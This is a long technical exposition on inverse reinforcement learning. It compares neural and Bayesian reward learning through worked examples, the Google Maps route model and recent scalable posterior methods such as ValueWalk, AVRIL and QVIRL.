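All these tests took place in laboratories and simulators. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes Google's route-recommendation system, which learns from real drivers. Its MDP has 200 million states, and training the final model took a total of 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many processors.

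Google had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of policies would grow with the square of the number of road segments. A road segment's reward is the same for every trip that passes through it, so the system can compute it once, store it, and find each route with a fast algorithm.

The training method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, assumes that a driver weighs all possible continuations for the next H road segments, then follows the single best route. With H = 1 it reduces to the action-by-action Boltzmann model, and with unlimited H to the path model of Ziebart and colleagues. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the path model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that it may also be closer to how people plan.

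In nine test cities, they compared several ways of representing the reward. The table shows how often the predicted driving route exactly matched the driver's and the average negative log-probability of the actual route (lower is better).

| Reward | Exact matches | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Weighted features | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 3.59 |
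| Separate number for each road segment | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus separate numbers | 50.3% | 2.88 |

The neural network on its own was less than one percentage point better than weighted features. Most of the gain came from giving each road segment its own adjustable number. These numbers make up nearly all of the system's 360 million parameters, while the network has only 144,000. The choice of behavioural model mattered even less. With the best reward, the action-by-action model matched 49.9% of routes, the path model 50.1% and the new method 50.3%. The version the paper labels "Bayesian" is the action-by-action model with a point estimate, so these figures don't measure how well a full posterior would have done.

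Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, which Barnes and colleagues could test only in the nine cities, the relative gain was 24.1%.

Some learned rewards correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the map's penalty and produced the right directions.

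### Newer work on transfer and robots

The Google system applies its rewards to the same roads it learned them from. Much of the work published in 2026 concerns the harder case, in which the environment changes. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy for a new environment suffers both from errors in the reward, which come from the original demonstrations, and from errors in the learner's knowledge of the new transitions. The usual procedure estimates the reward first and then plans with it as if it were correct. The paper instead takes the new environment into account while learning the reward.

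Villin and colleagues gather more evidence instead of restricting the form of the reward, as Fu and colleagues did. Their learner first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until it has a reliable estimate, then chooses the environments that will reduce its remaining uncertainty most. They prove a bound on how many demonstrations it needs to infer a reward that works under any transition probabilities, and the bound's rate does not depend on how many environments are available. This guarantee is stronger than AIRL's in one respect, because it doesn't require the reward to depend only on the state, but the method infers the weights of given features and does not train a network from raw input.

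Roboticists are moving neural IRL from simulators to real robots and adding new kinds of input. *TaRL* (2026) is about learning rewards from tactile demonstrations, and *Beyond Pixels* (2026) is about learning rewards for real robots from only a few demonstrations. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) combines IRL with a model of the environment that the robot learns while it operates.

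### Judging instead of demonstrating

A neural reward function can learn from data other than demonstrations. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that demonstrations are often the wrong kind of data. They proposed training a network on a person's feedback about an agent's behaviour, such as which of two attempts is better, while the agent learns from the network's output. They call this reward modelling and treat IRL as the special case in which the feedback consists of demonstrations.

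Critics see two shortcomings in IRL. Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and IRL assumes that people simply pursue their own reward, even when this is a poor way to communicate it. For example, a person who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence, which is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while a robot watches.

Leike and colleagues argue mainly that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. A demonstrator has to work out which actions lead to a good result, while a judge only has to recognise the result and can leave the rest to reinforcement learning. An agent that copies people will rarely do much better than they do, but one trained on their judgements can, because people can recognise performance better than their own. Leike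 and colleagues acknowledge exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where the answer may be as hard to judge as to produce, although asking for an explanation as well can help.

A reward learned from human judgements must still generalise. In Leike and colleagues' results from nine Atari games, the reward a network learned from human preferences followed the true score closely in some games, including Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. IRL also keeps an advantage over learning from judgements when people's behaviour has already been recorded. Google, for example, already had recorded trips, and asking drivers to judge as many routes would have been impractical.

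### What a single network leaves out

From a Bayesian point of view, these experiments repeatedly show the familiar ambiguity, and the networks' outputs don't reveal it. The cost that the almond-pouring robot learned fitted its demonstrations, but a policy trained on it usually failed when the cup moved. The network still returned a precise cost for every position, without indicating which costs the demonstrations supported and which were guesses. A posterior would ideally have shown the difference. In Google's test cities, rewards with a separate number for each road segment produced better routes than weighted features did, but gave the drivers' actual routes about 8 billion times less probability on (geometric) average, which suggests that their predictions were far too confident. Adding the neural network corrected most of this in the test cities, but Google could detect the problem only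 because it had millions of other trips to check against.

The danger is greatest for inputs unlike the training data. Leike and colleagues note that common networks extrapolate in straight lines, so the reward they compute can head towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. An agent seeking high rewards may then end up in the situations where the reward is least reliable. They consider uncertainty estimates desirable for this reason, and because an uncertain agent could defer to a person or ask for feedback where it would help most.

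Defenders of the neural approach can reply that a network's architecture and penalties favour some of the rewards that fit over others, and that designers can build what they know into both. Fu and colleagues ruled out potential shaping by removing an input from g, without computing a posterior. In Binaryworld, shared parameters let a small network work out the reward for blocks it had never encountered. With enough data, many differences between the remaining candidates stop mattering for the task, which designers can check by testing the resulting behaviour. A posterior has to start from a prior anyway. Leike and colleagues make a similar complaint about cooperative IRL, a two-player version of the problem much like Russell's paperclip game. They argue that it replaces the difficulty of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior over rewards.

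This reply is convincing for Google Maps, where the system recommends routes on the same roads it learned from and was tested on 10 million held-out trips. It is weaker for the disabled ant. Restricting the reward to states was a good guess about the true reward, but an ant trained on the learned reward still scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues could measure that gap because they had written the true reward themselves, but nobody has the true reward for a human demonstrator.

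## One small problem solved both ways

A cat chooses ten times between two cushions. It picks cushion A eight times and cushion B twice. Each choice stands alone, with no future to plan for, so the Q-value of choosing a cushion is just its reward. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r_A − r_B.

A neural learner and a Bayesian learner can both use this likelihood and store the reward as a table of two numbers. Gradient descent updates two table entries the same way it updates millions of network parameters, so the neural learner doesn't need a network here.

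### Two free rewards

The neural learner maximises the log-likelihood, 8·log P(A) + 2·log(1 − P(A)), over the two rewards. Its slope in r_A is 8 − 10·P(A), the number of times the cat chose A minus the expected number under the model. The slope in r_B is the same with the opposite sign, so each training step raises one reward by as much as it lowers the other, and the sum r_A + r_B stays constant. Training stops when P(A) = 0.8, which means d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. If both rewards start at 0, they end at 0.69 and −0.69. If both start at 5, they end at 5.69 and 4.31.

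The Bayesian learner gives each reward an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference and the sum then each have a prior standard deviation of √2 = 1.41 and are independent of each other. Up to a constant, the log-posterior of the difference is

8d − 10·log(1 + exp(d)) − d²/4.

Its slope is zero where 8 − 10·P(A) − d/2 = 0, at d = 1.08. The curvature there is 10 × 0.746 × 0.254 + 0.5 = 2.39, so the bell curve that best fits the peak has a standard deviation of 1/√2.39 = 0.65. The true posterior is skewed slightly to the right, and numerical integration gives a mean of 1.16 and a standard deviation of 0.67. The sum does not appear in the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior.

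| Choices of A | d by gradient descent | d at the posterior's peak | Standard deviation of d | Standard deviation of r_A + r_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 1.41 |
| 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| 10 of 10 | no maximum | 2.13 | 0.83 | 1.41 |

With ten times as much data, the two answers for d nearly agree, and the posterior is much narrower. Gradient descent returns 1.39 from either ten choices or a hundred, so the user can't tell from the answer how much data it is based on. If the cat picks A every time, a larger d always fits better, so gradient descent keeps increasing d and its answer depends on when training stops, while the prior keeps the Bayesian answer finite.

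The two learners also predict differently. After the cat has chosen A 8 times out of 10, gradient descent gives a probability of 0.80 that it will choose A next time. The Bayesian learner averages the prediction over all values of d, weighted by their posterior probability, and gets 0.74.

### A cushion the cat has never seen

If the table had an entry for a third cushion, C, gradient descent would leave that entry at its starting value and the posterior would leave it at its prior. So suppose instead that the reward is r = w·x, where x is how many degrees warmer the cushion is than the room. Cushion A is one degree warmer (x = 1), B is one degree cooler (x = −1) and C is three degrees warmer (x = 3). Now r_A + r_B is always zero, so the formula, rather than the cat's behaviour, removes the ambiguity about the sum for both learners.

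The difference d is now 2w. Gradient descent again sets it to ln 4, so w = 0.693 and the reward for C is 3 × 0.693 = 2.08.

With a Gaussian prior on w (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the posterior peaks where 16 − 20·P(A) − w = 0, at w = 0.60. The curvature there is 40 × 0.770 × 0.230 + 1 = 8.09, which gives a standard deviation of 0.35. C's reward is 3w, so its estimate is 1.81 ± 1.05, compared with 0.60 ± 0.35 for A. The uncertainty grows with distance from the middle of the data. There is about a 3% chance that w is negative, which would make C the worst of the three cushions. Averaged over the posterior, the probability that the cat would choose C over B is 0.88, while gradient descent gives 0.94. If the cat chose A 80 times in 100, the posterior for C would narrow to 2.05 ± 0.37.

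Both learners take it for granted that the reward is a straight line in temperature. A cat may like a little warmth and hate heat, which a second weight v can express:

r = w·x + v·(x² − 1).

The new term is zero for both A and B, so the ten choices provide no information about v. Gradient descent therefore leaves v at its starting value. C's reward is still 2.08 if v starts at 0, but it is 6.08 if v starts at 0.5. With a standard Gaussian prior on v, the Bayesian learner's standard deviation for C rises from 1.05 to about 8.1. Its earlier figure of ±1.05 was correct only on the assumption of a straight line, because a posterior covers only the possibilities included in the model.

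*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses a larger version of r = w·x to learn rewards for Atari games. A network first learns the features. These are then frozen, and the method samples from the posterior over the weights of the network's last layer. The likelihood has the same form as the cat's, with whole trajectories in place of cushions. Like the straight line's posterior, this one covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the features.

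### Where a network keeps its prior

In the cushion problem, the starting values of r_A + r_B and v acted like an unstated prior. Starting values have a similar effect in large networks. A reward model for a chatbot is usually an existing language model that developers retrain to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two such models that one developer trained on the same choices. When the models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

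Christian and colleagues found the same tendencies in the original language models, before any reward training. When they trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings, the difference appeared again and was surprisingly durable. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias in which reward models slightly favour text generated by the language model they started from.

A Bayesian can also choose a bad prior, but at least it is explicit. Nobody chose the preference for "Love" over "Freedom" as an assumption about what people want, and finding it took a search through each model's entire vocabulary.

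### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Neural training often includes an explicit prior, as in Wulfmeier and colleagues' penalty on large parameters. The usual penalty is weight decay, c·|θ|² for parameters θ. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a short argument that it amounts to a Gaussian prior. If J(θ) is the negative log-likelihood, minimising J(θ) + c·|θ|² is the same as maximising exp(−J(θ))·exp(−c·|θ|²), the likelihood times a Gaussian. The result is the most probable set of parameters, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

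With c = ½, gradient descent on the one-weight model therefore reaches w = 0.60 and a reward of 1.81 for cushion C, exactly the peak of the Bayesian posterior. It doesn't produce the ±1.05 uncertainty, and for this reason *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) doesn't count the MAP estimate as fully Bayesian.

In the table with two free rewards, the same penalty pulls r_A + r_B to zero. This is arguably more misleading than leaving the sum at its starting value, because the learner now returns 0.54 and −0.54 wherever training begins. That looks like a finding about both rewards, but the posterior for the sum is 0 ± 1.41.

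The equivalence also depends on the training algorithm. *Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas inversos mal-postos* (2025), a Portuguese text on inverse problems, notes that shrinking the weights a little at every step matches the penalty under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. To sample the whole posterior instead of finding only its peak, the learner can add random noise to each step of gradient descent with weight decay. According to *Lecture notes* (2026), the parameters then keep moving around the peak and, in the long run, visit each value in proportion to its posterior probability.

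### Older methods as most probable rewards

Ng and Russell's linear programme also has a penalty, λ·Σ|R(s)|, which Ramachandran and Amir use to connect the two approaches. They state a theorem that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the programme returns the MAP estimate of their own model under a Laplacian prior. They omit the proof, but half of it follows from the form of the prior, which is proportional to exp(−λ·|R(s)|) for each state. Its logarithm, summed over states, gives Ng and Russell's penalty.

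The other half fits less well, so the theorem describes a similarity between the methods more than an equivalence. Ng and Russell add up the margins by which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives, so doubling a margin doubles its contribution. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, widening a margin adds less and less once the action is clearly the best. In the first cat's room, with rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.5, Ng and Russell's programme returns 1 for sun and −1 for shade, a gap of 2. With one observed action per state and α = 1, the most probable reward has a gap of only 1.06. The two agree when λ is below about 0.26, because both then put the rewards at their limits. If we treat the term Z as a constant, as Ramachandran and Amir do, the most probable reward is 1 in both places, which does not explain the cat's behaviour.

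In 2011, Choi and Kim replaced the Boltzmann likelihood with the more general exp(β·f), where f can be any score for how well a reward fits the demonstrations. They showed that each of five earlier algorithms finds the MAP estimate for some choice of f and prior.

| Algorithm | Score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from trajectories | Demonstrator's value minus the best possible value | Uniform |
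| Maximum margin | The same difference, or its square as a penalty | Gaussian |
| Game-theoretic method | The learned policy's lead over the demonstrator on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the learned and observed policies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the demonstrated paths | Uniform |

Ng and Russell's work has a uniform prior in this table and a Laplacian prior in the earlier 2007 theorem because the two refer to different algorithms from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The theorem concerns the algorithm for a fully known policy, while the table concerns the one that learns from sampled trajectories.

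The proofs in Choi and Kim's *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) take only a few lines each. Under a uniform prior, the most probable reward is the one with the highest f, so almost any method that maximises a score could be added to the table. Recasting the methods this way is still useful because it makes explicit how each one ranks rewards, but it doesn't turn the scores into degrees of belief. Maximum entropy's f is a log-probability of the data, but the first score in the table is not. With exact values, a reward of zero everywhere gets the best possible first score, as it did in the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning.

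Once the prior is explicit, the data can also help set it. The 2015 paper treats β and the prior's mean and spread as unknowns too. On grids where the demonstrator made no mistakes, the algorithm raised β far above its default of 1, and the learned policies lost significantly less value than with β fixed. Learning β this way wouldn't work for the cat with two cushions without a strong prior, because only the product of β and d affects the cat's choices.

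### The peak or the average?

A user who needs one reward from a posterior can take its peak or its mean. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean because IRL posteriors typically have several peaks, and the highest may not be representative. Choi and Kim preferred the peak because the mean averages over every reward, including infinitely many that contradict the demonstrations, and so can contradict them itself.

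The example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the demonstrator always tries to move right. The learner is given the three zeros and has to infer the rewards at the two ends, which must lie between 0 and 1. Its priors are Gaussians centred on the true values, with a variance of 1. Planning with the most probable reward gives the right policy. Planning with the mean reward makes the agent stay at the left end, and with uniform priors the agent also chooses the wrong action in the second state.

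The limits on the rewards explain much of this. Gaussians that wide are almost flat between 0 and 1, so their averages within the limits are 0.47 and 0.54, even though they peak at 0.1 and 1. Assuming that an agent at either end stays put when it tries to move outwards, heading right from the left end is worthwhile only if the left reward is less than about 26% of the right one. The learner therefore starts with a mean far from the true rewards, and one set of noisy-looking choices isn't enough to correct it. Given those inaccurate beliefs, staying put is the best choice on average.

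Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on larger grids and concluded that the peak was consistently better. Their results support this when the learner used the correct Gaussian prior. The peak then gave smaller errors in both the weights and the value of the resulting policy in all four settings where the mean was available. With a uniform prior, the peak lost less value in three of the four settings, but the mean was closer to the true weights in all four. In a simulated car race, a demonstrator who liked speed reached the goal in about 20 steps, while the policy from the peak took 25 and the policy from the mean took 33. The means were computed with MCMC, so some of their error may come from the sampling.

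These examples don't answer Ramachandran and Amir's worry about several peaks. Suppose a learner is 30% sure that a cushion's reward is very close to −1 and 70% sure that it is somewhere around 1, with these possibilities represented by Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5. The narrow peak is more than four times as high as the broad one, so the most probable reward is −1, although the cat probably likes the cushion. This happens because a peak's height measures probability per unit of reward, not the total probability of the region around it. The mean is 0.4, which has the more likely sign but describes neither possibility well.

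Even when the posterior has only one peak, the peak's position depends on which variable the learner uses. The first cat's posterior peaks at d = 1.08, which corresponds to choosing A with probability 0.75. If the learner expresses the same posterior in terms of that probability, the peak is at 0.79. The "most probable" answer changes even though the probability of any given range of values stays the same.

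The mean can also be less informative than it seems. Lazzati and Metelli derived a formula for the average of all the rewards that fit a known policy, using priors they designed to treat policies equally. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the average reward for an action is, up to scale, the logarithm of the ratio between that action's probability and the most likely action's probability. For a cat that picks A exactly 80% of the time, this gives 0 for A and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for B, the same difference that gradient descent found. In problems with many steps, such a reward mainly favours repeating what the demonstrator did, like the reward log π(a|s) in Rawat and Rust's example.

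## Whether a posterior can be computed for large problems

A learner can choose between a posterior's peak and its mean only if it can compute the posterior. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for two cushions, but for most of the time since Ramachandran and Amir's paper, it was infeasible for a robot or a video game. The amount of computation required has been the main practical objection to Bayesian IRL.

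### Why the computation is slow

As with PolicyWalk, each candidate reward requires solving a planning problem, because the likelihood depends on Q*. This takes a fraction of a second when the states fit in a small table. When the states are images or long lists of measurements, the learner has to train a neural network by reinforcement learning for every candidate. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such training easily takes hours and that a random walk would repeat it thousands of times. At an hour each, 10,000 candidates would take more than a year.

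Guided cost learning needs only small policy improvements between updates because it has to find just one good reward function. A sampler, however, needs an accurate likelihood for every candidate reward function because it uses the ratio of two probabilities to decide whether to move to that candidate.

Random walks also slow down as the number of unknown rewards grows. Suppose each state's reward has an independent normal posterior with a standard deviation of 1. Moving one reward up or down by 1 at random lowers the log-probability by 0.5 on average. Moving 100 rewards at once by the same amount lowers it by 50 on average, so the walk would almost never accept the move. If each of the 100 rewards moves by only 0.1, the average drop is again 0.5, but random steps partly cancel out, so the walk needs about 100 of them to move each reward by 1. PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time, which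 avoids the large drops but takes at least 100 steps to change all 100 rewards.

### Solving fewer planning problems

One way to avoid planning is to look at what other demonstrators did. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the learner has records of demonstrators whose rewards it already knows, such as doctors whose notes state the aims of treatment. It estimates the likelihood of a new demonstrator's action from these records:

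P(s,a | R) ≈ Σ_j K(d_j)·K′(e_j) / Σ_j K′(e_j).

Here d_j is the distance between the new state-action pair and the pair in record j, and e_j is the distance between the candidate reward R and that record's known reward. K and K′ are kernels, bell-shaped functions that give nearby records more weight.

Suppose three other cats have preferences of 0, 1 and 2 for cushion A over cushion B, and chose A 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. The learner estimates how often a cat with a preference of 1.2 would choose A by averaging these rates with weights that depend on how close each cat's preference is to 1.2. With a kernel width of 0.5, the weights are about 0.04, 0.73 and 0.22, and the estimate is 0.75, compared with an exact Boltzmann probability of 0.77.

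Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that lead to the same behaviour as the true one, given unlimited data and known rewards that cover the possible rewards well enough. But each additional parameter makes the possible rewards harder to cover. Even on a grid of 25 cells with a separate reward for each, the posterior mean was wrong in some cells. On a larger grid, they inferred only two weights, one for each coordinate.

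Their hardest test was a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which a separate network compressed the treatment and 46 patient measurements into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps, their method's rewards led to better policies than those of AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method. The demonstrators in this test were policies trained on known rewards, so planning was still needed, but before the inference. Hospital records could replace this planning only if the notes describe the doctors' aims precisely enough to turn them into numbers.

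Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, still plan for each reward they test, but try to choose those rewards well. They fit a Gaussian process to the likelihoods of the rewards tested so far and use it to predict the likelihoods of untested rewards, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The learner next tests the reward with the largest expected improvement over the best one found.

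This failed at first because an ordinary kernel treats rewards with very different numbers as unrelated, whereas potential shaping can change the numbers a great deal without changing behaviour. So they describe each reward by how it scores a demonstration τ compared with random trajectories τ′ of the same length from the same starting state:

ρ = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))],

where R(τ) is the total discounted reward. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from every total, which cancels out of the fraction. It also adds a term for the final state, but discounting makes that negligible on long trajectories. The windowsill cat's original and shaped rewards therefore end up at practically the same point.

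In a grid where the agent collects coins, Balakrishnan and colleagues' method had to solve 16 planning problems on average to match the demonstrator's performance, while the original Bayesian method had to solve about 630. However, their method succeeded in 70% of runs and the original in 80%. The coin reward had only three parameters, and they left rewards with more parameters to future work. Their Gaussian process describes uncertainty about how well each reward fits, which is not yet a posterior over rewards.

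Rewards that fit the demonstrations better weren't always better rewards. A simulated robot arm learning to reach a target succeeded less often late in the search. The search had found rewards that explained the demonstrations better but counted the arm as having arrived when it was still far away.

### Sampling Q-values

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues removed the planning step. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values instead of rewards. It computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values and uses the rearranged Bellman equation to recover the reward, which is needed to compute the prior.

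In the first cat's room, Q* is 10 for staying in the sun and 9 for crossing into it from the shade. Suppose the sampler proposes raising the 10 to 10.5. It can then compute the new rewards and action probabilities without planning. The reward for staying in the sun becomes 10.5 − 0.9 × 10.5 = 1.05, and the reward for crossing into it becomes 9 − 0.9 × 10.5 = −0.45. The other two rewards stay the same. With β = 1, the probability that a cat in the sun stays there rises from 0.71 to 0.80.

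The prior applies to rewards, so converting it into a prior over Q-values requires a correction for how the conversion stretches or shrinks volumes:

p(Q) = p(R)·det(I − γP̄),

where P̄ gives the probability of moving from each state and action to each next state and best action. Omitting the determinant made little difference in practice.

These formulas are also easy to differentiate once a smooth version replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the derivatives to guide its moves through the space of Q-values. A single proposal can be far from the current sample and still be plausible. Bajgar and colleagues timed three samplers on grids of different sizes. The table shows how many seconds each sampler took to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

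| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, better proposals made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gave a further factor of 24.

On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors. The demonstrator always headed for a goal that ended the episode. The goal's true reward was 10, but the posterior also included mildly negative values, provided that the other states had negative rewards too, because the demonstrator might have been hurrying to end the episode. A single estimate of the reward would have hidden this possibility.

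When states are continuous, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a Q-network. It learned to balance a pole, swing up a double pendulum and land a simulated spacecraft. It reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but took 2 to 19 hours per task, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### One Q-network for many rewards

AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference. Instead of collecting samples, it looks for the member of a simple family of distributions that comes closest to the posterior. One network, the encoder, takes a state and outputs a mean and a variance for its reward, which define a Gaussian q. A second network outputs Q-values. Training adjusts both to maximise

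Σ [ log P(a|s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ·log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)) ],

where the sum runs over the demonstrated steps. The first term rewards Q-values that predict the demonstrator's actions. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps q close to the prior. The third ties the networks together by requiring q to give a high probability to the reward that the Q-values imply. A single training run replaces the thousands of planning problems.

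Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive-care records, in one of the few tests of Bayesian IRL on real human decisions. It predicted more accurately than five rival methods whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and whether they would also give antibiotics. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, as one would expect.

The weakness of Chan and van der Schaar's method is that each set of Q-values implies one reward, so a single Q-network can't represent a distribution of rewards. They themselves call training the Q-network and the reward distribution together "theoretically suspect". Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and the Q-values imply a reward of 0 in some state. The variance of q that maximises the formula is then 1 − λ, so the user's choice of λ determines the stated uncertainty, however often the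 learner has observed the demonstrator in that state.

Later tests found the same problem. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on a nine-state grid. With λ = 0.1 it essentially returned the prior, and with λ = 0.5 it gave almost no uncertainty about the reward in any state. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the same research group, also reports that the uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request. Mandyam and colleagues found the opposite error on a four-cell grid, where AVRIL gave too much uncertainty about a reward that it should have identified.

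### Ensembles of networks

A simpler way to get uncertainty from neural networks is to train several with different random starting values and measure how much their outputs differ. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), such ensembles are the most common method for reward models trained on human feedback. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different starting values alone produced a diverse set of reward functions. It also tests dropout, which trains one network and then runs it many times with randomly chosen units switched off.

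The networks in an ensemble can differ without representing a posterior, as the cat with two cushions shows. However many networks there are, they all reach a difference of 1.39 between the two rewards, whether the cat has made 10 choices or 100. They differ only in the sum of the rewards, and only by as much as their starting values did. The ensemble's spread therefore reflects the ambiguity that more data can't remove, but not the uncertainty that comes from having little data.

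Bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different random resample of the choices, helps with this. With 8 choices of A out of 10, the resampled estimates would typically vary by about 0.8, close to what the likelihood alone implies. But about one resample in nine would contain only choices of A, and its estimate would grow for as long as training continued. As in the small example, the disagreement between large networks where there are no data depends on how they were initialised and trained, and nobody chose those settings to express a belief about rewards.

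### A distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues presented in Montréal in August 2026, combines the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's focus on Q-values. QVIRL has a distribution over Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it, whereas AVRIL had a distribution over rewards and a single set of Q-values.

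For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a short list of numbers called an embedding, e. The covariance of two Q-values is

Cov(Q₁, Q₂) = σ₁σ₂·k(e₁, e₂),

where the kernel k is close to 1 if the embeddings are similar. Covariances matter because Q-values tend to be wrong together. Behaviour shows which of two actions is better, but adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. The value of a state also depends on the values of the states that follow.

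To get the reward, the learner needs the distribution of the highest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussians is not Gaussian and has no simple formula. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussians with covariance c, the exact mean of the maximum is

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), with ω² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c and ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. There is a similar formula for the variance. Clark's method treats the result as a Gaussian, compares it with the next action's Q-value in the same way, and continues until it has included every action.

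Suppose the Q-values for staying in the sun and leaving it have means of 10 and 9.1, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Their maximum then has a mean of 10.10 and a standard deviation of 0.95. The mean is above 10 because leaving might be the better action. The reward for staying has a mean of 10 − 0.9 × 10.10 = 0.91 and a standard deviation of only 0.31, because the Q-value for staying and the maximum rise and fall together and most of the uncertainty cancels. If the learner ignored their covariance, it would calculate a standard deviation of 1.31, more than four times as large.

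The likelihood also needs an approximation, because the average of the Boltzmann formula over uncertain Q-values has no exact expression. QVIRL divides each difference between Q-values by √(1 + 3β²v/π²), where v is the variance of the difference. This makes the prediction less confident when the Q-values are uncertain. In the example, v is 1 and the probability of staying falls from 0.71 to 0.69.

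Training then minimises

−Σ log P(a|s) + KL(q_R ‖ prior),

where q_R is the distribution over rewards. The first term favours Q-values that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises rewards that are far from the prior. Standard variational inference would average the log-probability of each action over the posterior, while QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability, so its objective only resembles the standard one.

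In a finite table, Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the two terms. In continuous environments, the learner can compare the posterior with the prior only at a sample of states and actions, and the user has to set a weight for the second term. That weight affects the learner's estimated uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues recommend including in the sample states that the demonstrator never visited, for example from runs of the learner's own policy, because uncertainty matters most there.

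### Comparison with a reference posterior

Bajgar and colleagues first tested QVIRL on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each. These grids are small enough for ValueWalk, whose 5,000 samples served as the reference. The researchers gave AVRIL knowledge of the environment's transitions, which the original version lacks, and tuned its λ on ten other grids to match the reference as closely as possible.

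| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log-density of the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from the reference posterior over rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from the reference policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

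QVIRL's calibration was almost perfect, but good calibration alone is easy to achieve here because Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the same distribution that they gave the learner as its prior. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also be right about 90% of the time, with a log-density of about −2.52. The demonstrations contain so few steps that they provide little information about the 64 rewards.

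The policies are better evidence that QVIRL learned something. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, planning with QVIRL's mean reward scored 70.8, compared with 75.4 for ValueWalk and −22.2 for AVRIL.

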